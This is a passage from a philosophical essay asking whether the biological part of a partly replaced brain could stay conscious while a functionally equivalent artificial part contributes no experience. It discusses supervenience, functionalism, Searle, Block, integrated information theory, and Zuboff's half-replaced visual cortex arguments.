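# Could the biological part of a brain stay conscious while a functionally equivalent artificial part is not?

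## The replaced brain part and what it means for consciousness to supervene

Philosophers of mind often use imagined surgery to work out what consciousness depends on. Arnold Zuboff's *What Is a Mind?* describes an operation in which a surgeon replaces a person's visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, with an electronic device. The device receives what the old tissue would have received and sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that tissue would have sent. Suppose the patient then wakes and accurately describes the room, including a red lamp on the table and a nurse by the door. She reaches for the lamp and finds it, and when the nurse asks whether anything looks different, she says no.

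Does she still have visual experience? The question is about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Her experience may be unchanged, since the device does everything for the rest of her brain that the cortex used to do. Or the remaining tissue may still be conscious, so that she hears the nurse and feels the sheets, while the device adds nothing to her experience. This second answer is the remainder position, which holds that the biological remainder, the brain tissue left after the operation, can be conscious while its functional replacement part contributes no experience.

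In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Jacques Mallah describes this view without holding it himself. He suggests that people who deny that the right causal pattern is enough for consciousness could suppose that only the non-artificial part of a brain gives rise to it. The person's consciousness would then become more and more partial as surgeons replace more of the brain. On this view, the patient's experience of sound need not fade when her visual experience disappears.

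Defenders of the position agree that the patient talks and moves as a sighted person would, and critics find it hard to believe that someone could do all that without visual experience. Zuboff thinks the idea is absurd, and David Chalmers argues against it using a series of cases in which chips replace neurons one at a time. Their opponents usually suspect that living tissue matters in its own right. All of these are claims about what experience depends on, which philosophers usually state in terms of supervenience.

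### Supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the position of every molecule of pigment. El Greco did not paint her copy, and it would sell for much less at auction. But it cannot differ from the original in the arrangement of colours and shapes on the canvas, because nobody could change that arrangement without moving some pigment. The arrangement therefore supervenes on the painting's microphysical properties, but the price does not.

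A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* calls B the supervenience base and gives an equivalent formulation, that sameness in B guarantees sameness in A. To refute a claim of supervenience, one needs a possible pair of cases that match in B but differ in A.

Whether a property supervenes depends on what the base includes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but whether the bill is a real dollar does not, since a flawless counterfeit has the same ink in the same places. Whether it is real supervenes only on a wider base that includes who printed the bill and where.

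A difference in the base can exist with or without a difference in what supervenes on it. Two people might feel exactly the same pain even though the electrochemical details in their brains differ. So a defender of the remainder position needs to do more than point out that silicon differs from tissue. Anyone who claims that experience supervenes on a particular base also needs to explain why it does.

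Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even dualists, who take mind and matter to be distinct, accept this. The agreement does not settle the patient's case, because replacing her visual cortex with a device changes her brain physically. A difference in her experience would therefore be compatible with supervenience on the physical as a whole. The disagreement is over which physical facts her experience supervenes on.

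### Functional organisation, replacements and duplicates

One candidate is the brain's functional organisation, the pattern of causal dependence among its inputs, internal states and outputs. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies such an organisation by giving:

1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of different states that it can be in;
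3. rules stating how the next state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the system's inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

The specification does not restrict what the components are made of. A physical system realises the organisation if one can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the causal relations among the parts match the rules. Neurons might do this, and in principle silicon chips might too.

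A brain has many functional organisations, because it can be divided into parts coarsely or finely. At a very coarse grain, the two hemispheres could count as a system of two components. Chalmers means a grain fine enough to determine everything the person is able and disposed to do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, though a coarser level might be too. Two systems are functional duplicates (Chalmers calls them "functional isomorphs") if they have the same organisation at that grain and are in corresponding states. Without the requirement of corresponding states, a man who is awake and his sleeping twin might count as duplicates, even though their experiences differ.

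A functional replacement is an artificial part that, given the same inputs, affects the rest of the brain in the same way as the tissue it replaces. Stathis Papaioannou (2013) distinguishes this from an aid in *Digital Consciousness*, a mailing list post. A wheelchair helps a man with an arthritic knee get around, but an artificial joint does the knee's work. A calculator wired into someone's head would be an aid, like the wheelchair, whereas the device in the patient's head is a replacement, like the joint. It has to match the old cortex for every possible input, including those that never arrive.

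In a simplified example, a brain has only three parts: a visual unit V, a speech unit S and a movement unit M. V receives light from the eyes and sends a signal to S and M. A surgeon replaces V with V*, a device made of a different material that gives the same output as V for every input.

| Light at the eyes | Signal from V | Signal from V* | Next state of S, with V or V* | Next state of M, with V or V* |
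|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 1 | 1 | Ready to say "red" | Hand pulls the lever |
| Green lamp | 2 | 2 | Ready to say "green" | Hand releases the lever |
| No lamp | 0 | 0 | Ready to say "dark" | Hand stays still |

In the table the present signal alone fixes the next states of S and M. The result does not need that simplification. Let S and M have some memory, so that the state of S at moment *t* + 1 depends on its own state at *t* and on the signal *v* that it receives at *t*:

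S(*t* + 1) = *f*(S(*t*), *v*(*t*)), and likewise M(*t* + 1) = *g*(M(*t*), *v*(*t*)).

The swap itself does not change the states of S and M. V* then sends the signal that V would have sent, so S and M go into the states they would have gone into anyway. The hand therefore moves as it would have moved, the scene in front of the eyes is the same as it would have been, and V* receives the light that V would have received. The same reasoning applies at every later moment. If S and M also send signals back to the visual unit, those signals match as well. If V has a memory of its own, V* must match V's output for every sequence of inputs.

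The argument depends on one assumption, that V affects S and M only through its signal. If living tissue also influences its neighbours by releasing chemicals or heat, a functional replacement would have to reproduce those effects too.

None of this presupposes a view about consciousness. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) makes the same point about a stranger replacement, in which tiny operators replace some of the neurons and keep adjusting the remaining ones to the states they would have been in if nothing had been replaced. He remarks that, whatever one's theory of mind, it is uncontroversial that the remaining neurons end up in those states.

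V* matches V from the outside, but its inner workings may be quite different. The patient with V* is therefore a duplicate of her former self at the grain where V counts as one component, but perhaps not at the grain of single neurons. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that such coarse replacements might still preserve the organisation that matters on Chalmers's definition, because a grain is fine enough if it determines the system's capacities for behaviour. A critic who thinks that experience depends on the finer workings of the visual cortex can ask for a device that copies those workings as well. For the three-part brain, we can assume that V and V* have no relevant inner structure, so that they differ only in material.

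### Three candidates for the base

The table has no column for experience. To add one, somebody has to decide which facts experience supervenes on, and there are three candidates:

1. The functional organisation of the whole. The relevant facts are the components V, S and M, the states they can be in, the rules that connect them, and which states they are in now. Material does not count.
2. The material and states of the biological remainder alone. The relevant facts are what S and M consist of and what they are doing. Whatever sits in V's place counts only through its effects on them.
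3. The functional organisation of the whole together with what every part is made of. Here it counts whether V's place holds living tissue or silicon, even if the signals are the same.

Chalmers defends base 1 as the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that functional duplicates of a conscious system have the same experiences as a matter of natural law. Base 3 suits the kind of biological theory Mogensen describes, on which consciousness is essentially a certain functional organisation of neural tissue, much as water is essentially liquid H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Since base 3 includes everything in base 1, anything that supervenes on functional organisation alone also supervenes on base 3. People who insist on base 3 are therefore making the further claim that two systems with the same organisation could differ in experience because they differ in material.

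People can easily state the remainder position without noticing which base they have in mind. The suggestion that only the non-artificial part of the brain gives rise to consciousness might mean that the facts about S and M fix the patient's experience, which is base 2. Or it could mean that each part of a brain contributes experience if and only if it consists of living tissue, in which case the material of V matters and the base is 3. The patient's *belief* that she sees may also have a different base from her experience. The arguments for and against the remainder position depend on which bases one chooses for experience and belief.

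### What "could" means

The definition of supervenience contains the word "can", and the remainder position contains it too. It has at least three strengths.

In the weakest sense, something could be so if we can describe it without contradiction, which rules out a married bachelor. To be metaphysically possible, it must also be consistent with what the things in question are. "Water without hydrogen" is not a contradiction, but if water is H₂O, such water is metaphysically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, treats logical and metaphysical possibility as covering the same range of possible worlds, though it grants that this can be disputed. The strictest sense is possibility under the actual laws of nature. Under the Wiedemann–Franz law, for example, a metal's electrical conductivity varies together with its thermal conductivity. A metal that broke this law would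 involve no contradiction and could perhaps exist in a world with other laws, but it could not exist in ours.

Whatever the laws of nature permit is also possible in the two weaker senses, but the reverse does not hold. A philosopher can therefore call the same scenario possible in one sense and impossible in another. Chalmers thinks that zombies, physical copies of conscious people with no experience at all, are metaphysically possible, but like almost everyone he denies that the laws of nature allow them.

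The strength of the claim determines what would count against it. Zuboff maintains that sameness of function guarantees sameness of experience as a matter of logic, so one coherent description of a patient who has V* and lacks visual experience would refute him. It would not refute Chalmers, who grants that such cases may be intelligible and claims only that the laws of our world exclude them. He compares this to physics, where imagining a world without relativity does not refute Einstein. A patient deciding whether to have the operation would want to know about the actual laws, and the remainder position is most interesting when its defenders make a claim about those laws.

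Whether anyone could build the device is a separate, difficult question. Papaioannou imagines an engineer copying a single neuron from the visual cortex. The engineer has to record how the cell's firing threshold changes with sodium, potassium and calcium concentrations, acidity, temperature, and the time since it last fired, and then make a part that responds to all of these and can stimulate its neighbours electrically or by releasing neurotransmitter. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues more generally that a function constrains what can perform it, and that neuroscience has found so much going on in brains that very different materials are less likely to be able to do the same job than philosophers used to assume.

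If Cao's doubts are right and only neurons could do what neurons do, then a silicon visual cortex of the required kind is impossible, but it doesn't follow that a silicon visual cortex would lack experience. Mogensen stresses that Chalmers's principle is a conditional: *if* a functional duplicate of a conscious brain is possible under the laws of nature, it has the same experiences. This can be true even if no duplicate in another material is possible. Zuboff adds that sceptics about his view can't consistently object that such replacements are infeasible, because they assume them in their own favourite stories, in which someone's qualia change or vanish while all the functions stay the same.

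Engineering difficulties do not much help defenders of the remainder position either. If they claim that the laws of nature allow a conscious remainder joined to a functional replacement that contributes no experience, they need the laws to allow the replacement. If the laws forbid it, defenders can still make a conditional claim of their own, that such a part would contribute no experience if it existed.

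## Why biological tissue might matter

The device in the patient's head sends the rest of her brain the same signals that her visual cortex used to send. Anyone who thinks the device adds nothing to her experience needs a reason to believe that the old tissue did more than send signals. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed several reasons, which support different versions of the remainder position.

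### Searle on simulation and causal powers

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is about whether running the right program could be enough for a machine to understand language. One reply he considers is that a program could simulate the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagines a man operating a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The man follows instructions about which valves to open, and correct Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the order in which the neurons fire, but he holds that this is not enough to copy the brain's causal power to produce mental states, just as simulating a fire on a computer is not enough to burn anything down.

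Searle allows that things other than neurons could have this power. He thinks Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and that we would have to investigate to find out, just as we would to learn whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He denies only that running the right program guarantees a mind.

The comparison with fire suits a brain simulated inside a computer, where it moves nothing in the outside world. It suits the patient's device less well, because V*, the replacement for the visual unit V in the three-part brain, does drive the speech unit S and the movement unit M. A follower of Searle therefore has to distinguish V's power to change the states of S and M, which V* shares by stipulation, from V's power to produce visual experience, which V* may or may not share. Searle gives a reason not to infer that V* produces experience merely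 because it sends the right signals. But that reason is not evidence that V* fails to produce experience, and Searle does not identify what enables neurons to produce it.

### Block on roles and realisers

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, looks for a more specific answer in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (online 2025, print 2026). He distinguishes a computational role from its realiser. The role is a pattern of causes and effects among inputs, internal states and outputs. The realiser is the physical mechanism that fills the role. For example, glass and cast iron are both fragile, since both break under a hammer, but glass breaks because of its disordered molecular structure and cast iron because of tiny cracks.

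For some processes, only the role matters. A machine with gears and a machine with electrical relays can both add in the full sense. Block asks whether consciousness is like this. On the *Mindscape* podcast, he gave the physicist Sean Carroll the contrasting example of freezing, in which a liquid turns into a crystalline solid. A computer can carry out the computations involved in freezing without anything in it freezing. Carroll worried that such examples depend on a trick, because a person inside a simulated storm would report getting wet. Block replied that he should not have spoken of simulation. He is asking whether implementing the computations of a conscious brain is enough to make any physical system conscious, and he thinks nobody knows.

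Block suggests that the brain's electrochemical signalling may be a realiser that matters. A signal typically travels along a neuron electrically, crosses to the next neuron as a chemical and then becomes electrical again. Block sees a hint that this matters in animal evolution. Research from 2023 indicated that comb jellies were the earliest branch of the animal family tree, and during at least one stage of life their nervous system is almost purely electrical. More complex animals evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems, not from comb jellies. Block told Carroll that newer evidence might count against the 2023 result and that the question was unsettled.

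Even if the result stands, it gives the remainder position little support. Electrochemical signalling may have helped animals by making learning easier, or by making it easier for one neuron to inhibit another. Those are functional advantages, and V* has every functional advantage of V that affects the rest of the brain. We cannot learn from the history of comb jellies what would happen if an electrical system matched an electrochemical one in this way.

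In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar calls Block an "organicist", someone who holds that only a biological organism could have a mind comparable to a human one. Block described a weaker position to Carroll. He said that when we ask whether an unfamiliar being is conscious, we have to extrapolate from ourselves, either from the computations in our brains or from the mechanisms beneath them. He sees no reason to prefer either, so he would give each a probability of 50%. This makes the remainder position a serious possibility, but it is not an argument that the position is true.

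Block also denies that the material matters in itself. Our neurons use ions such as calcium, potassium and chloride, and he allows that neurons with different ions but a similar mechanism might also support experience. His proposed supervenience base is therefore functional organisation together with the mechanisms that carry it out. This puts it between base 1, which is functional organisation alone, and base 3, which adds what every part is made of. If he is right, an artificial visual cortex that worked electrochemically might contribute experience, while a silicon chip that sent the same signals might not.

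*Does consciousness require biology?*, a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about Block's paper, replies that the realisers are themselves computational at a lower level, because whatever realises a role also fills some lower-level role. At a synapse, for example, one cell releases a chemical, the chemical binds to receptors on the next cell, and ions flow in. Something else might be able to produce the same pattern of causes and effects. Block anticipates this reply and answers that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that is not computational, unless we accept a version of "it from bit", the hypothesis that the physical world is fundamentally made of information.

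Block may well be right that the search for ever lower-level mechanisms ends somewhere. But he already allows that the ions could be different, and if it doesn't matter what a mechanism's parts are made of, it is hard to see what could matter except how they affect one another. His hypothesis then looks like functionalism at a finer level of detail.

Someone could still hold that the biological part of a brain stays conscious while the artificial part is not, without claiming that living tissue is special. They would only have to claim that two parts can send the same signals but differ inside in ways that matter to experience. For example, if experience depends on finer organisation than Chalmers requires, such as the organisation inside each synapse, a device that matches only the signals from the visual cortex could leave the patient without visual experience. A more detailed copy in any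 suitable material could restore it.

SelfAwarePatterns raises another difficulty that is harder to answer. If the crucial mechanism affects behaviour, it presumably does so through the signals that neurons already send, and another mechanism could supply those signals. If it does not affect behaviour, it is unclear how a scientist would discover that it was crucial.

### The analogy with water

A philosopher who thinks the material matters can develop the comparison with water. If water is essentially liquid H₂O, a sample must be both liquid and H₂O to count as water, which rules out ice and petrol. Hilary Putnam imagined another liquid, XYZ, which fills lakes and quenches thirst as water does but has a different chemical composition. Philosophers usually conclude that XYZ is not water, even though it behaves like water.

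Experience might likewise be a certain kind of organised activity in neural tissue. A brain under deep anaesthesia would then lack experience because its tissue is in the wrong state, just as ice is H2O but isn't liquid. A silicon duplicate of a brain would have the right organisation but still lack experience because it isn't made of neural tissue, just as XYZ behaves like water but isn't H2O.

The analogy also helps us picture a partly replaced brain. Suppose someone replaces half the water in a glass with XYZ. The remaining H₂O is still water, and the XYZ does not become water by mixing with it. If being conscious is like being water in this respect, the remainder position follows, because each part of the brain would keep or lose its contribution regardless of what happened to the other parts. But that is a substantial assumption, and Mogensen uses the same analogy while treating consciousness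 as a property of a pattern across the whole brain.

A more basic problem is that many kinds do not depend on composition. Mercury and petrol are both liquids, for example, though neither is H₂O. So a functionalist can agree with everything the biological theorist says about water and reply that being conscious is more like being liquid than like being water.

Chemists had good reason to identify water with H₂O, because its molecular structure explains why it boils when it does and why it dissolves salt. We would have a similar reason to identify experience with activity in neural tissue if the tissue explained some feature of experience that its functional organisation did not. Nobody has found such a feature. The water analogy is therefore not evidence for the biological view, though it makes the view intelligible and suggests what evidence for it would look like.

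### Integrated information theory

A different reason to deny that signals are enough comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, whether its elements are neurons or logic gates. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, explains the two ideas that matter here:

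1. **Integrated information**, written Φ. To find it, a theorist divides the system where the division makes the least difference and asks how much its structure of causes and effects changes. If every element works independently of the others, nothing changes and Φ is 0.
2. **Exclusion.** Two systems overlap if they share parts. Of all the systems that overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.

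On this theory, two systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ in consciousness. A network with feedback loops, in which each element influences the others, can have a high Φ. A longer chain in which signals only travel forwards might give the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited period, but its Φ is 0 because no later element affects an earlier one. Blackmon notes that Oizumi and colleagues used such cases in 2014 to show that the theory allows "zombies" of a kind, which behave like conscious systems but have too little integration to be conscious.

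Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues extended this to computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They designed a basic stored-program computer that simulated small networks of on/off units, so that each network and its simulation were functionally equivalent. When they applied the theory's measures to both, the computer did not have the same causal structure as the network it was simulating, whatever function the network performed. According to the theory, the two would therefore differ in experience.

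Under this theory, the effect on the patient's experience depends on how her device works inside. If an engineer built it with one chip for each neuron and copied all the causal connections, including the feedback, the brain's causal structure would stay the same, and so would her experience. The theory gives living tissue no special status. But if the device were a conventional computer, the biological remainder might have more integrated information on its own than any system that included the device. The remainder would then be conscious and the device would lie outside the conscious system, as the remainder position requires. Whether this would happen depends on quantities that nobody can calculate for something as large as a brain.

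The exclusion rule implies that, before the operation, the tissue that will become the remainder is not a conscious system in its own right, because it is only part of a larger conscious system. After the operation it may be one, even though the surgeon has not changed that tissue and it goes through the same states and receives the same signals as it would have without the operation. Blackmon makes the general point with two physically identical systems that undergo the same influences. Under the rule, one is not conscious because it is part of a larger system with more integrated information, while its duplicate is conscious because it is not part of such a system. A defender who relies on the theory therefore cannot also hold base 2, on which the material and states of the remainder alone fix the patient's experience.

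Blackmon thinks the theory should drop exclusion and allow conscious systems to overlap. The remainder could then have been conscious before the operation, as one of many conscious systems in the patient's head, and would stay conscious afterward. This would bring the theory closer to base 2, but not all the way, because the amount of integrated information in a system can still depend on conditions around it. Blackmon admits that it is strange to think of one brain as containing many overlapping conscious systems. It also becomes unclear which system we mean when we ask whether the patient still sees.

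### Whether only living tissue could do the job

Some writers who emphasise biology claim instead that no artificial part could do everything living tissue does. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel separates the two claims with the example of a frog. One biological theorist holds that an ordinary computer could never match a frog's behaviour and general functional sophistication. Another accepts that a computer might match the frog but thinks it might still not be conscious, perhaps because it is made of silicon rather than carbon. Only the second theorist disagrees with the functionalist about how a successful replacement would affect experience.

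Cao argues that very different materials are unlikely to be able to perform the same functions as neurons. According to Pelczar, Cao thinks biology is necessary because it makes a functional contribution that nothing else can make, while Block thinks its contribution is not functional.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) suspects that biological properties matter, though he acknowledges that the idea of replacing a brain cell by cell has great intuitive force. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he argues that subjective experience is based in cognitive processes that are part of a metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps an organism alive. Anil Seth similarly argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

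Suppose only a living organism can be conscious. The patient is still a living organism. She breathes and digests, and the tissue around the device has its own metabolism. To conclude that the device contributes no experience, we need the stronger premise that each contributing part must itself be alive. Saad makes a related point in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, arguing that many views that closely link consciousness to biology do not specify the link that matters most for whether AI could be conscious.

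Arguments from the living body have the same gap. Enactivists hold that perceiving is interacting with the world, and that its physical basis includes the body and its movements as well as the brain. But the device preserves this interaction when the patient looks at the red lamp and reaches for it. If the interaction is what matters, enactivism is a reason to think she still sees. To support the remainder position, an enactivist would have to add that living tissue must carry out every stage of the interaction.

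If Cao is right, nobody can perform the operation. Zuboff thinks this would not affect his argument. One of his examples is retinene, a light-sensitive chemical in the retina that triggers signals in nearby neurons. Perhaps the laws of nature allow nothing else to do what it does. Even so, Zuboff says, retinene would contribute to vision only through its pattern of effects on the mental functions, and if a substitute with the same effects could exist, it would preserve the experience.

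Chalmers's principle also survives Cao's objection, because it is conditional. But if the laws of nature rule out silicon duplicates, the principle is only trivially true of them. Every silicon duplicate those laws allow would be conscious simply because there would be none, and for the same reason it would be equally true that none is conscious. The two sides would have a real disagreement about silicon only if they asked what would happen under other laws, which Chalmers's principle does not cover. Zuboff's claim does cover them, because he takes the link between function and experience to be a matter of logic.

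Replacement would also have to be impossible for every part of the brain that contributes to experience. A defender of the remainder position needs only one such part, however small, that some device could replace, because the question about experience would still arise for that part.

### Whether evolution could have kept qualia in order

Zuboff's objection to biological theories does not depend on anyone being able to build an artificial replacement. He supposes that the look of red depends on a chemical x in the visual system and the look of blue on a chemical y, and that x and y could be swapped without changing how the visual cortex affects the rest of the brain. Natural selection could not have favoured an animal with x and y in the right places over one with them scattered at random, because both would respond to the world in the same way.

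The quality we experience when we see something red also returns when we remember or imagine it, so x would have to occur in the right places then too. Zuboff asks what could have distributed x so neatly. He concludes that if qualia depended on such details, they would very probably be chaotic, or perhaps all alike, while we dealt with the world as successfully as we do now. Since our experience is orderly, he thinks qualia must depend on function.

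A biological theorist can answer part of this. Traits that selection does not act on directly are often orderly because they come along with traits that it favours. Human blood is red throughout the body because the haemoglobin that carries oxygen is red, although the colour has no useful function there. The realisers in Block's argument could be like haemoglobin. They perform the relevant functions in actual brains, even if something else could have done so, and selection for those functions would have brought the realisers with it. Zuboff gets disorder by assuming that x and y can replace each other freely, and the theorist can deny that the mechanisms of a real brain vary so freely while their functions stay the same.

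This explains why the same function might reliably go with the same quale, but not why the quale suits the function. Pain feels bad, and we avoid what causes it. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and we sort coloured things accordingly. If chemistry alone determined how things felt, injuries might have consistently felt pleasant while we still avoided them. Similarly, chemistry determines the colour of blood, but blood doesn't have to be red to carry oxygen, and some marine worms have green blood.

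The theorist has a stronger case with a version of base 3 that gives material and organisation different roles. Neural tissue could determine whether there is any experience at all, while its organisation determines what the experience is like. Orange would then look similar to red because of how the brain's colour states are related, and natural selection shaped those relations. It would still be a coincidence that our ancestors' brains were made of a material that allows experience, but a much less surprising one than a vast number of chemicals being in exactly the right places.

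This version avoids the disorder that Zuboff predicts. But besides the evolutionary objection, he asks how such details could be communicated across the brain. We speak and think about our qualia, so whatever determines whether we have them should be able to affect the speech centre. The material of the visual cortex cannot do so in the patient's case, because V* sends the speech unit exactly what V would have sent. If neural tissue determines whether she sees the red lamp or has no visual experience, she will say that she sees it in both cases.

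## Replacing the visual cortex in one piece

A biological theorist might conclude that what the patient says about the red lamp proves nothing about her experience. Zuboff concludes that she must still see. Once we know that she will speak, act and think as she would have done with her own visual cortex, he argues, we also know that her experience is the same:

1. The device affects the rest of her brain exactly as her visual cortex would have done.
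2. She will therefore speak, act and think exactly as she would have done with her visual cortex in place.
3. If her experience could have been different, she might have said, done or thought something different.
4. Her experience is therefore the same as it would have been.

Step 1 stipulates what the device does, and step 2 follows from it much as it did for the three-part brain. Step 3 claims only that someone whose vision had changed or vanished would at least be able to say so, not that people report every change in their experience. By step 2, the patient cannot honestly say that their vision has changed or vanished. Zuboff remarks that anyone who isn't startled at this point has probably not understood the argument.

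The argument depends mainly on step 3, which has to hold even when the rest of the brain is in exactly the states it would have been in with the original cortex. The step sounds obvious because a woman who went blind while reading would normally notice and put the book down. But when damage to the visual cortex blinds someone, the cortex stops sending its usual signals to the rest of the brain, whereas the patient's device keeps sending them. In her case, step 3 amounts to the claim that experience cannot change unless speech, action or thought can change too. Someone who thinks that living tissue matters in its own right will deny this, so Zuboff has to show that denying it leads to absurd results.

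Zuboff first considers pretence, which can keep behaviour the same while the mind behind it differs. A man with failing eyesight might pretend to see well to keep his driving licence. Zuboff accepts that this happens, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting behaviourism, which defines mental states as dispositions to behave. But the patient isn't pretending, even if she is wrong about her vision. To pretend, she would have to notice the loss and decide to hide it, and the parts of her brain that would do this are working just as they would if she saw normally.

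### One half of the visual field

Each half of the visual cortex processes the opposite side of what we see. Zuboff imagines a mad surgeon who secretly replaces only the left half of someone's visual cortex with a device overnight. Living tissue still processes everything to the left of the point the person is looking at, and the device processes everything to the right.

Suppose the surgeon does this to our patient, and the next day she looks at a point midway between two identical red lamps. The nurse asks whether the lamps look alike. The parts of her brain that compare them receive the same signals from both sides as they would have received before, so she says yes. What she experiences as she says it depends on who is right about the device:

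| What the device does for experience | Lamp on the left | Lamp on the right | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It preserves her experience | Looks red | Looks red | "They look alike" |
| It contributes no experience | Looks red | No visual experience | "They look alike" |
| It contributes a strange experience of its own | Looks red | Looks metallic, say | "They look alike" |

The remainder position predicts the second row. Zuboff thinks the second and third rows are both absurd, and they are harder to accept than a change in the whole visual field because the patient has normal vision on one side to compare with the other. She can also close her eyes and picture a red lamp, and her visual memory and imagination are unchanged. According to the remainder position, half of the scene is missing from her experience while she attends to it, yet when someone asks her directly about the difference,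 she honestly finds none.

A defender can at least explain the patient's answer. The parts of the brain that make the comparison receive signals, and in a normal brain the same signal always goes with the same visual experience, so people who judge by the signals describe their experience correctly. The device breaks this connection on one side, so the patient gets the answer wrong, much as a thermometer gives the wrong reading if someone holds a match under it. This explanation is consistent, but it treats her judgement about what she sees as a reading taken from outside her experience, and most of us think we know our experience more directly than that.

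### The patient who thanks the doctors

Zuboff also imagines that doctors freeze him soon after his death and revive him decades later. They tell him about a device that replaces the left half of his visual cortex, which his fatal injury had damaged. He worries that it will spoil the right side of his vision, but the doctors explain that they have already installed it. He can find nothing wrong with his vision on either side, so he thanks them.

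In this version the device preserves his experience, as functionalism requires. An opponent of functionalism has to give a different account of what happens, and Zuboff names the two alternatives in *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*.

In "A Change Expressed", the patient wakes up and complains that things on the right look wrong. But if the device sends the signals that the old tissue would have sent, his speech centre is in the same state as it would be with normal vision, so he can't honestly complain. If he does complain, the device isn't functionally equivalent to the old tissue, and the story is no longer about the kind of device in dispute.

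In "A Change Unexpressed", the patient thanks the doctors warmly although the right side of his vision is missing or metallic. Zuboff objects that with such vision the patient would bump into things on the right and plead for help. This is a poor reason, because the device guides his legs as well as the old tissue did and so won't make him bump into anything, and if he pleads for help, the case becomes "A Change Expressed". Zuboff gives a better reason in his original telling, where he points out that nothing in the patient's speech, memory or imagination could reflect the loss, and says that he can make no sense of such a loss.

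An opponent who accepts step 2 has to defend "A Change Unexpressed", a strange story in which a man sincerely thanks his doctors for sight he has lost, and wouldn't take it back however carefully he attended to his vision. Zuboff thinks this is contradictory, but it is only if we also assume that sincere speech about one's vision must match one's vision, which is close to step 3 again. The story clarifies what an opponent must accept, but doesn't give a separate reason to reject it.

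### From total absence to partial absence

Zuboff's opponents usually begin with a change that affects everything at once. Someone might have experienced red things since birth the way the rest of us experience blue things, and vice versa. He would still have learned to call fire "red", and he might have formed all the usual associations with its colour. Philosophers also imagine an automaton with the same pattern of mental functioning as a person but no qualia. Zuboff admits that both cases seem conceivable, and that their conflict with his own argument has sometimes struck him as an unresolvable paradox at the heart of the mind-body problem.

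He answers that anyone who allows the total cases must also allow partial ones. If qualia could be inverted or absent throughout a mind without affecting its functions, they would depend on some non-functional property. This might be the presence of chemicals x and y, which Zuboff supposes to underlie the looks of red and blue, or it might be whether a part consists of living tissue. But if such a property can vary everywhere without affecting the functions, it should also be able to vary in one place. If x and y were swapped in only the left half of the visual cortex, a red lamp on the right would look blue and a red lamp on the left would look red, but the person would still treat the two as the same colour.

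A total inversion leaves the person's experience consistent, but in a partial one, what he sees on the right clashes with what he sees on the left and with how he remembers and imagines colours, yet he gives no sign of it. Zuboff thinks this is clearly absurd. Since the partial cases would be possible if the total ones were, he rejects them all.

If replacing the whole brain with an artificial equivalent would remove all experience, then plausibly replacing one region would remove that region's experience. A critic can object that the brain's material may matter only as a feature of the whole, so that no single region's experience depends on what that region is made of. This critic can allow that a fully artificial brain would have no experience without accepting that a surgeon could remove the right side of someone's vision and leave the rest as it was.

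Someone who holds the remainder position cannot use that escape, because the position already includes partial absence. In one way, this makes it harder to defend than the claim that a wholly artificial duplicate would have no experience. Chalmers observes that if a system has no experience at all, there is in a sense nobody in there to be wrong. But the half-replaced patient is conscious. She hears and understands the question about the lamps and sees one of them normally, yet she gets the answer wrong.

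### Zuboff's complaint about Shoemaker

Sydney Shoemaker, another defender of functionalism, argues that absent qualia are impossible but allows that inverted qualia are possible. On his view, the particular way a headache feels is not a functional state, but one can still say in functional terms what it is to be in pain.

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, sets out Shoemaker's argument against absent qualia. On this argument, if absent qualia were possible, pain would have the same effects whether or not it felt like anything. But we can know about something only if it has effects, so we could not know how our pains feel. We do know how they feel, so absent qualia are impossible. Shoemaker replied to Block's criticisms of this argument in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*.

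Zuboff objects that Shoemaker judged absent qualia impossible and inverted qualia possible because he chose different kinds of examples for each. Shoemaker considers only a partial absence, which is absurd, and only a total inversion, which is plausible. He could have reached the opposite conclusions by considering a total absence and a partial inversion. Zuboff thinks that if Shoemaker had treated the two alike, he would have accepted that function determines both whether there are qualia and what they are like.

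The argument Block reports does not seem to depend on whether the absence is partial or total, so Zuboff's diagnosis may be unfair. But the complaint about unevenness still has some force. If red and blue qualia could be swapped with no difference in their effects, the same reasoning about knowledge would seem to imply that we could not know which of the two we have.

Shoemaker has an explanation of why someone might not notice an inversion. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers replies to Shoemaker's comments on a case in which a person's colour qualia suddenly change. Chalmers agrees that the person's beliefs and memories about colour would change too, so he would have no accurate memory of the old look to compare with the new one. This may explain why someone wouldn't notice a change over time, but it helps much less with the patient who has two lamps in front of her,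 because she doesn't have to remember how either of them looks.

### The Necker cube and the pawn

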